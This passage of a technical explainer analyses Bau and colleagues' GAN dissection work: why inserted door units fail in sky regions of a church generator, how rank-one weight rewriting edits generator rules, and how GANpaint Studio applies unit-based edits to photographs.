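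A larger patch might therefore succeed where a single cell fails. Some of the context would remain, since the other 492 units in every forced cell would still have the values for sky. The single-cell results are a fair test of whether forcing the door units in one cell is enough, but they don't show how much of the sky would have to be forced before a door appeared.

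## What happens to the inserted signal in later layers

In the supplement to their 2018 study, Bau and colleagues traced the door signal through the ten convolutional layers between layer4 and the final conversion to colour.

### Tracing the signal from layer to layer

They switched on the twenty door units at a sample of single layer4 cells and compared the numbers in each later layer with those from the unaltered run. Some units usually have large values and others small ones, so they divided each unit's change by that unit's average magnitude before taking the mean. As a formula, the change at layer $\ell$ is

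$$\Delta_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{u,p}\; \frac{|r'_{u,p} - r_{u,p}|}{m_u},$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the layer's numbers without and with the insertion, and $m_u$ is the mean absolute value of unit $u$. A change of 1 in a unit that averages 10 counts as 0.1, and so does a change of 0.05 in a unit that averages 0.5.

The change grew after layer4 and peaked at layer12. The layer14 result described earlier, a larger change near buildings than near trees or sky, used the same measure. Bau and colleagues also plotted separate curves for insertions that visibly altered the picture and insertions that didn't, but they don't give the values in the text.

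They describe the growth as amplification, though some of it may only be the signal spreading to more locations. An insertion overwrites 20 of the 32,768 numbers at layer4. If each of the 20 changes by ten times its unit's average magnitude, the mean change over the whole layer is 10 × 20 / 32,768, or about 0.006. By layer12 the signal can reach 76 by 76 of the 128 by 128 locations, or 35 per cent. If every number in that region changes by a tenth of its unit's average, the mean change over the layer is 0.035, almost six times as large as at layer4, even though each individual change is a hundred times smaller.

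Comparing places is more informative, because the signal spreads equally far from any two cells in the middle of the picture. The initial change is probably larger in the sky, where door units are likely to be near zero before the insertion. If so, insertions on buildings end with a larger change than insertions in the sky, despite starting with a smaller one.

### Suppression or missing support

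Bau and colleagues conclude that later layers can "veto" a door that does not suit its context. The questions they say their method could not answer include why a door cannot be inserted in the sky and how the generator suppresses the signal in later layers. Both the claim and the questions also appear in the record of their invited talk.

Bau and colleagues wrote more confidently in later work. In 2020 they said that the generator has learned a computational structure that prevents it from drawing a door in the sky, and in his thesis Bau called it a computational rule. These phrases describe the result of the insertions well enough, but they don't explain how the later layers produce it.

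One possibility is suppression, in which features that represent sky reduce the door signal, as the word "veto" suggests. Another is selective amplification, in which nothing reduces the signal, but it is too weak to produce a door unless features that represent wall add to it.

A toy model shows how hard it is to tell suppression from selective amplification. In this model, a later unit helps to draw a door whenever its total input is above zero, and the insertion always supplies a door signal of 2. The total might be 2 × door − 3 × sky under suppression, or 2 × door + 3 × wall − 6 under selective amplification.

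| Place | Door | Wall | Sky | Total under suppression | Total under selective amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sky | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Neither wall nor sky | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The two models make the same predictions for walls and sky. They differ only for a cell with neither, where suppression predicts a door and selective amplification doesn't. Bau and colleagues tested ordinary pictures, in which a cell without wall nearly always contains something else.

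Suppression and selective amplification both predict a smaller final change in the sky, so the layer14 result fits either. A curve for unsuccessful insertions that rose for several layers and then fell towards zero would favour suppression, while one that never rose much would favour selective amplification. But $\Delta_\ell$ measures only the size of a change, so it can stay high even if later layers cancel a door signal, because the cancelling values also count as changes.

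The group of insertions without a visible result may also mix cells in sky and trees with cells on an existing door, where the units were already close to their forced values and the insertion changed very little. An average over such a group is therefore weak evidence about the sky. The peak at layer12 is not evidence of suppression either, since a visible door could also produce its largest relative change there.

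### How far context can reach

The generator's design limits which parts of the picture can affect an inserted door. Layers 5 to 14 form five pairs, one for each grid from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256. Each pair first doubles the grid's width and height, so a region $w$ locations wide becomes $2w$ wide. Its two 3 by 3 convolutions then each extend the region by one location on every side, bringing the width to $2w + 4$.

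| Grid | Width after doubling | Width after two convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 2 | 6 |
| 32 × 32 | 12 | 16 |
| 64 × 64 | 32 | 36 |
| 128 × 128 | 72 | 76 |
| 256 × 256 | 152 | 156 |

The last layer converts each location to colour separately, so the width stays at 156. A single layer4 cell away from the edge can therefore affect at most 156 by 156 pixels, or 37 per cent of the picture. This region extends 62 pixels beyond each side of the 32 by 32 patch directly under the cell. The cell's influence is probably faint near the region's border, because pixels there connect to it through very few routes.

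The same reasoning works in reverse, starting from one pixel. Through the two convolutions on the 256 by 256 grid, that pixel depends on a window 5 locations wide. Each location on the 128 by 128 grid is two locations wide on the 256 by 256 grid, so the window comes from 3 locations on the 128 by 128 grid. Continuing down to layer4 gives the following widths.

| Grid | Locations needed after the convolutions | Locations needed before them | Locations needed on the next coarser grid |
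|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 4 | 8 | 4 or 5 |
| 32 × 32 | 4 or 5 | 8 or 9 | 4 or 5 |
| 16 × 16 | 4 or 5 | 8 or 9 | 4 or 5 |

One pixel depends on 4 or 5 of the 8 layer4 cells in each direction. The number varies with how the window lines up with the coarser grid, and the average is 156 / 32, or about 4.9.

Together, the pixels of one 32 by 32 patch depend on a 5 by 5 block of cells, made up of the patch's own cell and the 24 around it. Whatever keeps a door out of that patch must come from those 25 cells, the later layers' weights, or the edge of the picture. Grass five cells below can't affect the patch after layer4, although it may have influenced the layer4 values through the earlier layers.

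These figures also complicate the tracing result. Cells in the top row have no picture above them, so their influence covers at most 94 by 156 pixels, 40 per cent less than for a cell in the middle. In the second row the loss is 19 per cent. Because sky is usually at the top, sky insertions would have somewhat smaller values of $\Delta_\ell$ if it is a mean over the whole layer, even if the generator treated sky and wall alike. The actual loss of influence should be less than 40 per cent, because the influence is concentrated near the cell. A fair comparison would still leave out the outer rows.

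### The forced cell and its neighbours

In a sky cell, many of the 492 unforced units presumably still represent sky. Layer5 combines these with the twenty door units, so the sky units could counteract the door signal there. Any suppression in later layers may therefore happen mostly in layer5.

The surrounding cells also contribute from layer5 onwards. A wall next to the forced cell could support a door, and sky next to it could suppress one.

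The search for door units in the 2018 study offers a way to separate these influences. The study looked for cells without a door that would gain one if all 512 units were set to their average door values. This replaces all of a cell's original contents with the same values in every picture. If one cell gains a door and another doesn't, the difference must come from their surroundings or, near the edge of the picture, from the edge itself.

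This is an inference from how the search works, not one that Bau and colleagues make. They used the criterion only to choose training cells and did not report how many cells of each kind failed it. In the code, the search tries only five cells in each of 10,000 pictures, mostly where doors are common, and keeps the most successful ones, so a cell that was left out did not necessarily fail. The argument therefore applies to any cell where overwriting all the units fails to produce a door, but the number of such cells is unknown.

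Evidence from Bau's thesis, however, suggests that an object's neighbours are not essential to it. He cut patches out of a layer's feature maps, ran the remaining layers on each patch alone, and compared the results with same-sized pieces of complete pictures. The isolated patch usually produced the same object as it did in the full picture. In Progressive GAN, this held from layer4 upwards. If a door needed its neighbours, a door patch without them should often turn into something else.

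The two pieces of evidence may be compatible. An isolated patch keeps all its original values, which are already consistent with one another, and has no sky around it to conflict with them. An inserted door has twenty door values alongside 492 that may represent sky, and it is surrounded by more sky. A door may need no wall next to it but still be suppressed by neighbouring sky.

This inference is not reliable, because Bau's comparison covers patches of all kinds, and doors may depend on their surroundings more than most objects do. A patch can also contain several cells, so a door patch may include some of the wall. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that the neighbouring cells alone determine the result, and the other 492 units in the forced cell remain a strong candidate explanation.

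### Normalisation

Progressive GAN also rescales the numbers at every location, and this could strengthen or weaken the same forced values in different places. Karras and colleagues added the step, called pixelwise normalisation, to stop the generator's numbers from growing out of control during training. At each location it divides every unit's value by the root mean square of all the values there:

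$$b_u = \frac{a_u}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $a_u$ is the value of unit $u$ before normalisation, $b_u$ is the value after it, $N$ is the number of units, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. Normalisation removes differences in overall strength between locations but keeps the ratios between units at each location.

In the code for the church generator, each layer first normalises its input, then doubles the grid if necessary, applies the convolution, adds a constant to each unit and reduces negative values to a fifth of their size. An insertion overwrites the finished output of layer4, so layer5's normalisation is the next step. The strength of the door signal that reaches the layer5 convolution therefore depends on the other 492 units. If normalisation came before the insertion, the forced values would enter layer5 unchanged.

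In an invented example, the twenty door units are forced to 6 in two cells. Each of the other 492 units has a magnitude of 1 in the quiet cell and 4 in the loud cell.

| | Quiet cell | Loud cell |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 492 × 1 + 20 × 36 = 1,212 | 492 × 16 + 20 × 36 = 8,592 |
| Root mean square | 1.54 | 4.10 |
| Door units after normalisation | 3.90 | 1.46 |
| Other units after normalisation | 0.65 | 0.98 |

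The quiet cell favors the door in two ways. The door signal is 2.7 times as strong there, and the other units are weaker, at 0.65 compared with about 1 without the insertion.

Normalisation could produce a context constraint without any rule about doors if layer4 cells have large magnitudes on trees and sky and small magnitudes on walls. But clear sky has little detail, and if its cells have small magnitudes, normalisation would instead make a door easier to insert there. Measuring the average magnitude of layer4 cells on each background would show whether either condition holds, and requires no intervention.

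When all 512 units are overwritten, normalisation at layer5 cannot explain differences between pictures, because the forced cell has the same values and the same divisor in every picture. Differences can still arise in later layers, which normalise values that already include contributions from neighbouring cells.

A more direct test would be to insert doors with a church generator trained without normalisation. If insertion depended on context just as strongly, normalisation could not be the main cause. Karras and colleagues found that normalisation hardly changed the results with most datasets. Bau and colleagues compared Progressive GANs with and without it for another purpose, and found that normalisation increased the number of units matching object classes by 19 per cent.

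### Position in the picture

Church doors are near the ground and the sky is at the top, so a generator could keep doors out of the sky by restricting them to the lower part of the picture, regardless of what is there. A convolution uses the same weights everywhere, but it still gets some information about height from the edges of the grid.

At the edge, a 3 by 3 convolution needs inputs from outside the grid, and the network uses zeros for these. If every input and every weight is 1, the result is 9 in the interior, where all nine inputs exist, but 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. These values encode where the edges are, and each further convolution carries that information one location inwards.

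Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* that generators use positional information from zero padding. They gave a StyleGAN2 the same starting value at every location, which should have produced a uniform picture, but the images still had structured borders. When they removed the zero padding, a single colour or pattern covered the whole image.

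Xu and colleagues also trained Progressive GANs on photographs of faces. Without padding, the average distance between patches of generated and real images rose from 4.15 to 8.53, and the faces lost much of their structure, even though the first layer of a Progressive GAN already has separate weights for each location of the 4 by 4 grid. Adding explicit position information at the start of the network reduced the distance to 5.69. They measured image quality, so their results show that a Progressive GAN uses position, but not that position affects where a door can go.

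According to *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), intermediate layers can get positional information from padding, noise inputs, explicit position codes and aliasing. Aliasing is distortion that arises when a network changes resolution or applies nonlinear steps. The church generator has no noise inputs or explicit position codes, so only padding and aliasing remain.

After layer4, padding can affect the patch under a cell only if that cell is one of the 48 in the two outer rings of the 8 by 8 grid. It has no effect for the 16 cells in the middle, because their 5 by 5 blocks fit entirely inside the picture, as do the windows in the later layers.

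Layers 1 to 4 may still introduce information about position, because they have their own padding and the first layer treats locations differently. The layer4 values may therefore already encode height. In the middle of the picture, this information would act through the other units in the forced cell or through neighbouring cells. Height is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because churches have windows at many heights, and windows were the best places for a door.

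### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each candidate can be changed while the others stay fixed. The tests below start from a sky cell among the middle 16 where the usual insertion fails.

| Change | What it would mean if a door appeared |
|---|---|
| Overwrite all 512 units in the cell with values from a real door cell | The cell's other 492 units had prevented the door, directly or through normalisation |
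| Keep the cell's 492 sky values and replace the 24 surrounding cells with wall | The neighbours had prevented the door |
| Raise the forced values until the door signal after normalisation is as strong as on a wall | Normalisation had made the signal too weak |
| Move the cell and its 24 neighbours together to a lower place in the grid | Position had prevented the door |

The last change should make no difference beyond rounding error if the whole block stays in the middle of the grid. It would be more useful for sky cells near the top edge, where padding can affect the patch.

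Several candidates may also act together, in which case no single change would be enough. Copying a whole 5 by 5 block avoids this problem because the insertion is certain to succeed. A researcher could take a picture with a door under one of the middle cells and copy all 512 units of the surrounding block into the middle of a sky. The patch under the central cell depends only on this block, so it must show exactly the same door. This overwrites 12,800 numbers, compared with 20 in the usual insertion. The researcher could then restore the sky values one cell or one group of units at a time and see when the door disappears, which would identify the numbers that carry the context.

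To distinguish suppression from selective amplification, one could use dissection to find the units that best match sky and switch them off in the block around an inserted door. The door should then appear without any wall if the cause is suppression, but only after wall or brick units are switched on if the cause is selective amplification. Setting the sky units to their average values would be safer than setting them to zero, since zero can be an unusual value for a unit.

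Copying the signal at different depths would show where it is lost. The experiment would insert a door on a wall, copy the altered region from layer6 into a picture of sky, and run the remaining layers, then do the same with the region from layer8, layer10 and layer12. If a door copied at layer6 survives in the sky, layers 5 and 6 determine whether the door appears. If only a door copied at layer12 survives, layers well past the object units can still remove one.

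## Changing a placement rule by editing the weights

Inserting a door changes one picture but not the model's rules for generating others. David Bau's next project was to change such rules by editing the model's weights.

In MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* (2020), Bau traces the project to the model's failure to draw doors in the sky. The constraint reminded him of an "if" statement, which runs a step in a program only when some condition holds. He spent several sleepless nights looking through the layers for its equivalent. He came to see a layer as a kind of memory that holds many general rules, each linking one learned pattern to another. Anyone who could find a single line of that memory could replace it with something else.

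*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method for editing trained generators. In a blog post of the same title, Bau (2020) compares his earlier painting program to editing the fields of one database record, and the new method to editing a program's logic. He adds that most of the ideas he had tried for reprogramming networks didn't work.

### A layer as a memory

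Bau and colleagues describe a convolution by what each input location adds to the output, rather than by the usual account of how each output number is computed from neighbouring inputs. Each input location produces a 3 by 3 patch of output features, and the layer adds up the patches where they overlap. The feature vector at an input location is the key $k$, and the patch it produces is the value $v$.

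In a layer with 512 input units and 256 output units, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304. The weights then form a matrix $W$ with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and

$$v = Wk.$$

This only rearranges the weights, so the layer's output stays the same. The arrangement is useful because keys have recognisable meanings. When Bau and colleagues took one key from a StyleGAN2 church generator and searched other pictures for locations with closely matching features, they found similar parts of the scene. A key can therefore represent a condition such as "top of a tower", and its value a consequence such as a pointed roof.

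One matrix can store many such pairs. If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$ returns each value exactly, because multiplying $W$ by one key cancels every term but its own. A matrix with 512 columns can hold at most 512 such keys. Teuvo Kohonen showed in the 1970s that it can hold more if small errors are acceptable, using the weights that minimize the total squared error.

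On their project page, Bau and colleagues hypothesize that each layer of a generator is an optimal memory in Kohonen's sense. GAN training adjusts the weights to make pictures that pass as photographs, and no step measures how well a layer recalls a list of pairs. The hypothesis therefore has to be judged by how well it predicts which edits work.

The comparison with an "if" statement is also loose, because a matrix multiplication by itself can't make the effect of one part of the key depend on another. If $a$ is the part of a key in the twenty door units and $b$ is the rest, then $W(a+b) = Wa + Wb$, so the door units add the same pattern to the layer's output whether $b$ represents wall or sky. Making their effect depend on $b$ requires the generator's nonlinear steps, such as normalisation and the shrinking of negative values. The door signal may fade at these steps as it passes through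 the later layers.

### Deriving the update

Put the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. If the existing weights $W_0$ give the smallest total squared error, they satisfy the usual equation for a least-squares fit:

$$W_0 K K^T = V K^T.$$

Suppose a user wants the key $k_*$, for domes, to produce a new value $v_*$, for trees. The new weights should do this exactly and disturb the other pairs as little as possible:

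$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \lVert V - WK \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W k_* = v_*.$$

The standard way to impose such a condition is to add a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$, with one entry per output number. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero then gives

$$W_1 K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T.$$

Subtracting the equation for $W_0$ removes $VK^T$, which is fortunate, because nobody has a list of everything the layer has stored. Writing $C = KK^T$ and multiplying by its inverse leaves

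$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^T.$$

The condition $W_1 k_* = v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which applies the same update to language models, writes out the result:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0 k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the user wants and the value the layer gives now. $C$ records how often features occur and how often they occur together, and Bau estimates it by averaging $kk^T$ over a sample of generated features. The vector $d = C^{-1}k_*$ determines which keys the edit affects. For any key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda (d^T k)$, the fixed pattern $\Lambda$ multiplied by the number $d^T k$. This change is called rank-one because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of $d^T$.

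The direction $d$ does not depend on the new value $v_*$. An edit to domes therefore uses the same direction whether the replacement is a spire, a tree or a blank patch, and in this sense a rule has its own line of memory.

### An example with two features

Take an invented layer with two input features and two outputs, which stand for masonry and leaves. A roof has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 0). A dome has the key (1, 1) and the value (3, 0). The weights that store both are

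$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If roofs are three times as common as domes, counting three roofs and one dome gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To put leaves where domes were, set $v_*$ to (0, 3). The gap is (0, 3) − (3, 0) = (−3, 3), and $d^T k_* = 1$, so $\Lambda$ is (−3, 3) and

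$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -3 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The dome key now gives (0, 3), and the roof key still gives (2, 0) because the update direction includes the matrix $C^{-1}$. With $k_*$ itself as the direction, domes would still have changed as requested, but the roof key would have given (0.5, 1.5), which is mostly leaves.

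The edit leaves roofs unchanged here because two features are enough to separate two keys. If we add an arch with the key (0, 1), as common as the dome, the edit can no longer avoid changing other objects. The formula then changes roofs by a quarter as much as domes, and arches by three quarters as much. Roofs change least because they have the most common key, as expected when minimising the total error. A real layer has hundreds of features but far more than hundreds of different keys, so a real edit will usually change other objects slightly.

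### Real layers

A working layer also includes normalisation and other nonlinear steps, so no formula gives $\Lambda$ directly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d$ from the linear case and find $\Lambda$ by gradient descent:

$$\Lambda_1 = \arg\min_{\Lambda} \lVert v_* - f(k_*;\, W_0 + \Lambda d^T) \rVert,$$

where $f$ is the whole layer. In the 512-to-256 layer, the search adjusts 2,304 numbers instead of 1,179,648 separate weights. The smaller search matters because a user supplies only one example or a few. With every weight free to move, gradient descent can reproduce the examples without learning anything that carries over to other pictures.

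Their preferred version lets all the layer's weights change, but every ten steps it projects the change back onto the permitted direction. For an edit that covers more than one kind of key, the method allows several directions, and the rank of the change equals the number of directions.

Users can make this edit without seeing the algebra. They copy an object from one generated picture, paste it into another, and mark a few similar places where the change should apply. The copied features supply the new value, and the marked places supply the keys that determine $d$. In one demonstration, a user pasted a rider's helmet onto a horse's head and marked the heads of a few other horses. After about eight seconds of computation on one graphics processor, the generator drew hats on horses in many poses, though its training photographs had included no horses wearing hats.

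The same sort of edit works on other kinds of network. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues edited an image classifier so that the features of snowy road produced the output for ordinary road. An edit made with one altered picture of a police van reduced errors on several other kinds of vehicle in snow. On 246 standard test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, a loss of three images. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still uses the memory view, as does *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies it to language models that fill in masked words. This work supports the update as a practical tool, but it is weaker evidence that layers store rules as separate lines, since an edit can override a behaviour from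 somewhere other than where the network had stored it.

### Drawing one value by itself

If a value contains instructions for drawing, the generator should be able to draw from that value alone. Bau and colleagues tested this in the StyleGAN2 church generator by keeping the features at one location, setting those at every other location to zero, and running the remaining layers. This produced a small area of recognisable shapes.

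This result, like the isolated patches in Bau's thesis, suggests that the later layers can draw at least some objects without a surrounding scene. It does not show whether sky would suppress a door, because the other locations contain zeros rather than sky features.

### Turning domes into spires and trees

The most thorough measurements of rewriting come from two edits to the StyleGAN2 church generator. One replaces domes with pointed spires, which churches often have, and the other replaces them with trees, an arrangement that no photograph in the collection is likely to show. Both edits change only the seventh convolutional layer, and Bau and colleagues tested each on 10,000 generated pictures.

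They scored each edit by the share of dome pixels that the segmentation model relabelled as the intended class. To measure unwanted change, they hid the dome areas and compared the rest of the picture before and after the edit using LPIPS, which measures visual difference from the internal features of a trained network and is 0 for identical pictures. For the spire edit, they also showed online workers pairs of pictures and asked which looked more realistic, collecting 1,000 judgements for each rival method.

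| Method | Spire: dome pixels changed | Spire: unwanted change | Spire: judged more realistic than main method | Tree: dome pixels changed | Tree: unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 92.03% | 0.02 | – | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| Search over Λ alone | 80.03% | 0.10 | 53.7% | 59.43% | 0.13 |
| Direction from one picture | 90.14% | 0.04 | 48.8% | 39.72% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 38.1% | 41.32% | 0.45 |
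| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 10.16% | 0.31 |
| Pasting pixels | 69.99% | 0.08 | 8.9% | 46.44% | 0.09 |
| Pasting and blending pixels | 69.63% | 0.08 | 12.2% | 31.18% | 0.09 |
| Unedited generator | – | – | 63.8% | – | – |

Fine-tuning all the generator's weights to match the example changed fewer than half as many dome pixels to spires as the edit along $d$, and did far more damage elsewhere. Restricting the change to one layer helped a good deal. Restricting its direction as well cut the unwanted change from 0.29 to 0.02, which is good evidence that $d$ separates domes from most of the rest of the picture.

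Workers preferred the unedited picture to the one with spires 63.8 per cent of the time, so the edit made the pictures somewhat less realistic. They also slightly preferred the version that searched over Λ alone, even though it changed the area outside the domes more.

Part of the fall from 92 to 49 per cent must come from something other than the generator's rules, because the figures for the two pasting methods also fell, from about 70 per cent to 46 and 31. Those methods copy pixels onto the finished picture, where no later layer can change them. The generator may still account for some of the fall, if it has learned to keep trees off buildings and partly undoes the edit.

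The scoring is one possible explanation. Spires have no class of their own in this test, so a dome pixel counts as a success if the segmentation model now labels it as building, even if the edit produced only plain roof. The tree edit succeeds only where the model labels the pixel as tree, and a model that uses the whole scene to label each pixel may be less likely to do so on top of a tower. Trees also have ragged outlines, and sky visible between the branches counts as a failure.

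The edits also differed in rank, since Bau and colleagues allowed ten directions of change for spires and only one for trees. Rewriting can achieve more than 48.65 per cent for trees, because the search over Λ alone reached 59.43 per cent. The lower figure comes from a method that produces fewer trees in order to preserve the rest of the picture. Isolating the effect of implausibility would require two replacements of similar shape, each with its own label, and edits of the same rank.

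A plausible edit may also have only a small effect. In a face generator, an edit meant to add smiles raised the share of smiling faces from 78.37 to 84.37 per cent, and most of the rival methods produced more smiling faces. Bau and colleagues did not ask workers to rate the trees for realism, since a tree growing out of a church tower is meant to look unreal.

### Reversing the reflections in a kitchen

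The kitchen experiment is closer to the door constraint than the dome replacement is, because it changes how one object depends on another rather than what the generator draws at a place. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, switching on window units adds a window to the wall and brightens the reflections on shiny tabletops some distance away. Removing the windows dims those reflections.

Bau and colleagues tried to reverse this. They generated each of 15 kitchens twice, once with the window units on and once with them off. A user marked areas far from the windows where the reflected light differed between the two versions. The researchers then adjusted the weights of one layer so that the marked areas became dark when there was a window and bright when there wasn't, reducing the change to rank one every ten steps. They tried this at each layer and kept layer6, where a rank-one change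 fitted the examples best.

In the edited generator, tabletops dim when windows are added and brighten when windows are removed. A rank-one change adds one fixed pattern scaled by $d^T k$, so $d^T k$ must differ between a kitchen with a window and the same kitchen without one. A single direction among the features at the input to layer6 therefore carries enough information about the windows to reverse their effect on the reflections.

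This is the best published evidence that a relation between objects can depend on a small, editable part of a generator, but it has limits. The results are example pictures, with no count of how many new kitchens show the reversal and no measure of how much else changes. The researchers also found the direction by fitting the 15 pairs, not by computing $C^{-1}k_*$ for a chosen key, so the experiment doesn't test the formula's prediction of where a rule is stored. And the edit might leave the original link between windows and light intact and add a stronger opposite one. MIT News quotes Antonio Torralba, the senior author, as saying that such associations can be "not only located but reversed", but the experiment supports the claim about reversal better than the claim about location.

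### Doors in the sky

The page for Bau's thesis presents the rewriting of contextual rules as a follow-up to the GAN's failure to draw doors in the sky. However, none of the edits reported in the rewriting paper, on its project page or in the thesis adds a door to the sky. The reported edits give horses hats and longer tails, turn children's eyebrows into bushy moustaches, make trees sprout from towers, and remove watermarks, glasses, earrings and church windows.

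Bau took up the problem in a 2020 workshop talk, *Rewriting Generative Networks*. A slide headed "Doors in the sky? A difficult case." specifies a patch of sky above a rooftop as the context and a door as the replacement. The paper and thesis include no measurement of this edit, so the published results don't establish that rewriting can produce doors in the sky.

Even a successful weight edit would differ from lifting the constraint, because the generator would routinely draw doors above rooftops, whether or not anyone had switched on door units. With the constraint lifted, a door would appear in the sky if and only if someone inserted one.

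The memory view suggests why this would be hard to do with one edit to one layer. Suppose, as a simplification, that door features add the same amount to a key wherever they occur. Then

$$k_{\text{door in sky}} = k_{\text{sky}} + k_{\text{door in wall}} - k_{\text{wall}}.$$

An edit that affects only doors in the sky needs $d^T k$ to be zero for plain sky, plain wall and a door in a wall. By this equation, $d^T k$ is then also zero for a door in the sky, so the edit does nothing. An edit strong enough to help with doors in the sky must also affect at least one of the other three cases, most likely ordinary doors. That could be tolerable if it only made them a little larger or bolder. Real features don't add this neatly, so the argument shows only that such an edit is difficult. It applies less to the reflections, where the researchers wanted to change what happens both with and without a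 window.

The researchers acknowledged such limits. MIT News reports that some rules "appear edit-proof" and that some attempted changes failed, but it doesn't name the rules or the changes. Bau writes in his thesis that the method can change only certain kinds of rules. It is still unclear which kinds these are and whether they include the rule about doors.

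## Why switching on units gives only partial control

Editing a generator's weights changes every picture it makes afterwards. To add a door to just one picture, a user can instead use GANpaint, where a brush stroke switches on twenty units in the painted cells. The stroke sometimes has no visible effect, partly because of the surroundings and partly because an object usually depends on more of the layer than the twenty units named after it.

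### Painting on a photograph

The original GANpaint alters pictures that the generator has made itself, while its successor, GANpaint Studio, also accepts the user's own photographs. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, built it around the same layer4 numbers as the door experiment. The program looks for numbers $r$ from which the generator reproduces the photograph, and then applies the brush stroke:

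$$r' = (1-\alpha)\, r + \alpha\, s\, p_c .$$

Here $\alpha$ is 1 for the chosen units in the painted cells and 0 everywhere else. The vector $p_c$ holds the average activity of those units for object class $c$, and $s$ is a strength, which the user can set to low, medium or high. If a door unit averages 6 for doors, a strength of 1 sets it to 6 and a strength of 1.5 sets it to 9. A strength of 0 erases the object. The published examples vary the strength to change how an object looks, so they don't show whether a stronger stroke can add a door where a weaker stroke fails.

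Reproducing the photograph is harder than editing it. For pictures that the generator had made, the search recovered the original layer4 values with a correlation above 99.9 per cent. For real photographs, it got the rough layout right but lost detail, and the church generator left out people and vehicles altogether.

The Studio therefore adapts the generator to each photograph. It keeps the early layers, which settle what is in the scene, and multiplies the outputs of the later layers by factors $1+\delta_i$. A small extra network learns these factors by minimising

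$$\lVert (f'(r') - x) \odot (1 - \text{mask}) \rVert_1 + 0.1 \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $f'$ is the adapted second part of the generator, and the mask is 1 inside the brush stroke and 0 outside. The first term compares the new picture with the photograph outside the stroke, and the second keeps the adjustments small. The fit takes up to 30 seconds on a graphics processor.

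The first term excludes everything inside the stroke, so adding a missing door there does not improve the fit. Adaptation restores the photograph around an edit but probably does little to increase the number of places where an edit works.

Adapting the generator makes the edits look better. Bau and colleagues asked 206 online workers to judge 20 edited pictures, with 1,200 comparisons for each rival method. The workers preferred the unadapted generator's version in only 37.4 per cent of comparisons. They preferred Laplacian blending, an older technique for merging two images, in 47.2 per cent. With so few pictures, the adapted generator's small lead over blending could be chance. The workers were comparing ways to render an edit, so their votes don't measure how often a brush stroke produces the requested object.

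The context constraint makes the program easy to use. A stroke specifies only the type of object, such as a door, and its approximate position, and the generator sets the size, angle and style. In MIT News' *Teaching artificial intelligence to create visuals with more common sense*, Antonio Torralba calls the Studio "a drawing tool with a strong personality", since it may draw nothing when the user picks an impossible place.

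The same behaviour is an obstacle for a user who wants a surreal picture. When a stroke adds nothing, the user can't tell from the picture whether the place is unsuitable, the signal is too weak, or the units are a poor choice for that object. Some objects can't be added anywhere. For example, the Studio can't add a car to a church scene if the generator never learned to draw cars.

### Objects that appear without their units

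A set of units would give full control over an object if it were both necessary, meaning the object never appears without those units, and sufficient, meaning that switching them on always produces the object. The door units are not sufficient, because switching them on over a tree does not add a door.

Unit 314, the window unit that Bau and colleagues examined in the kitchen generator, isn't necessary for producing windows, since large windows often appear while it is inactive. Groups of twenty units are a fairer test than a single unit.

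Bau and colleagues ran that test in 2018 on a generator of conference rooms. For each of five object classes, they set twenty units to zero and counted how many of the object's pixels disappeared across 1,000 images. Most of the people, curtains and windows vanished. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms, so the result also depended on the type of room. In some scenes the generator replaced a window with something similar, such as a painting. A drop in window pixels can therefore overstate how much of the object was removed.

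One hypothesis is that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned no alternative to it. Chairs define a conference room, for example, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. This is plausible for chairs, but building codes can affect the generator only through its training photographs, and a photograph of a bedroom can easily leave out the window.

Another explanation is that common objects may simply have more units. The living-room generator had 65 sofa units in layer4, so zeroing twenty would leave 45 active. Zeroing progressively larger sets of chair units would help distinguish the two explanations. If chairs disappeared once all the chair units were off, and the rest of the room stayed intact, redundancy would be the better explanation. If chairs still appeared, or the rest of the room became distorted, the generator probably cannot draw a conference room without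 chairs.

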